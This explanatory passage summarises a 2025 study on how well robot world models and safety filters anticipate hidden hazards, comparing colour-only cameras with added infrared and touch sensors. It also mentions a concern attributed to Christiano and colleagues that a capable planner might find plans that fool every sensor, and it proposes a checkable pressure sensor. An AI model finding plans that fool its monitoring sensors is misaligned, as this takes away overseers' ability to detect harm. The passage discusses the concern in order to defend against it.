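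A camera may not show some dangers until it is too late to prevent them. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter that used only a colour camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle filled with rice. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once. Training with the extra sensors also made the robot safer, though more cautious, when it later had only the colour camera.

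Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might find plans that fool them all. A robot that pushes blocks is a much easier case. A pressure sensor under the vase would be cheap. If the world model had to predict the sensor's reading, a reviewer could check that number for a predicted fall before the arm moved.
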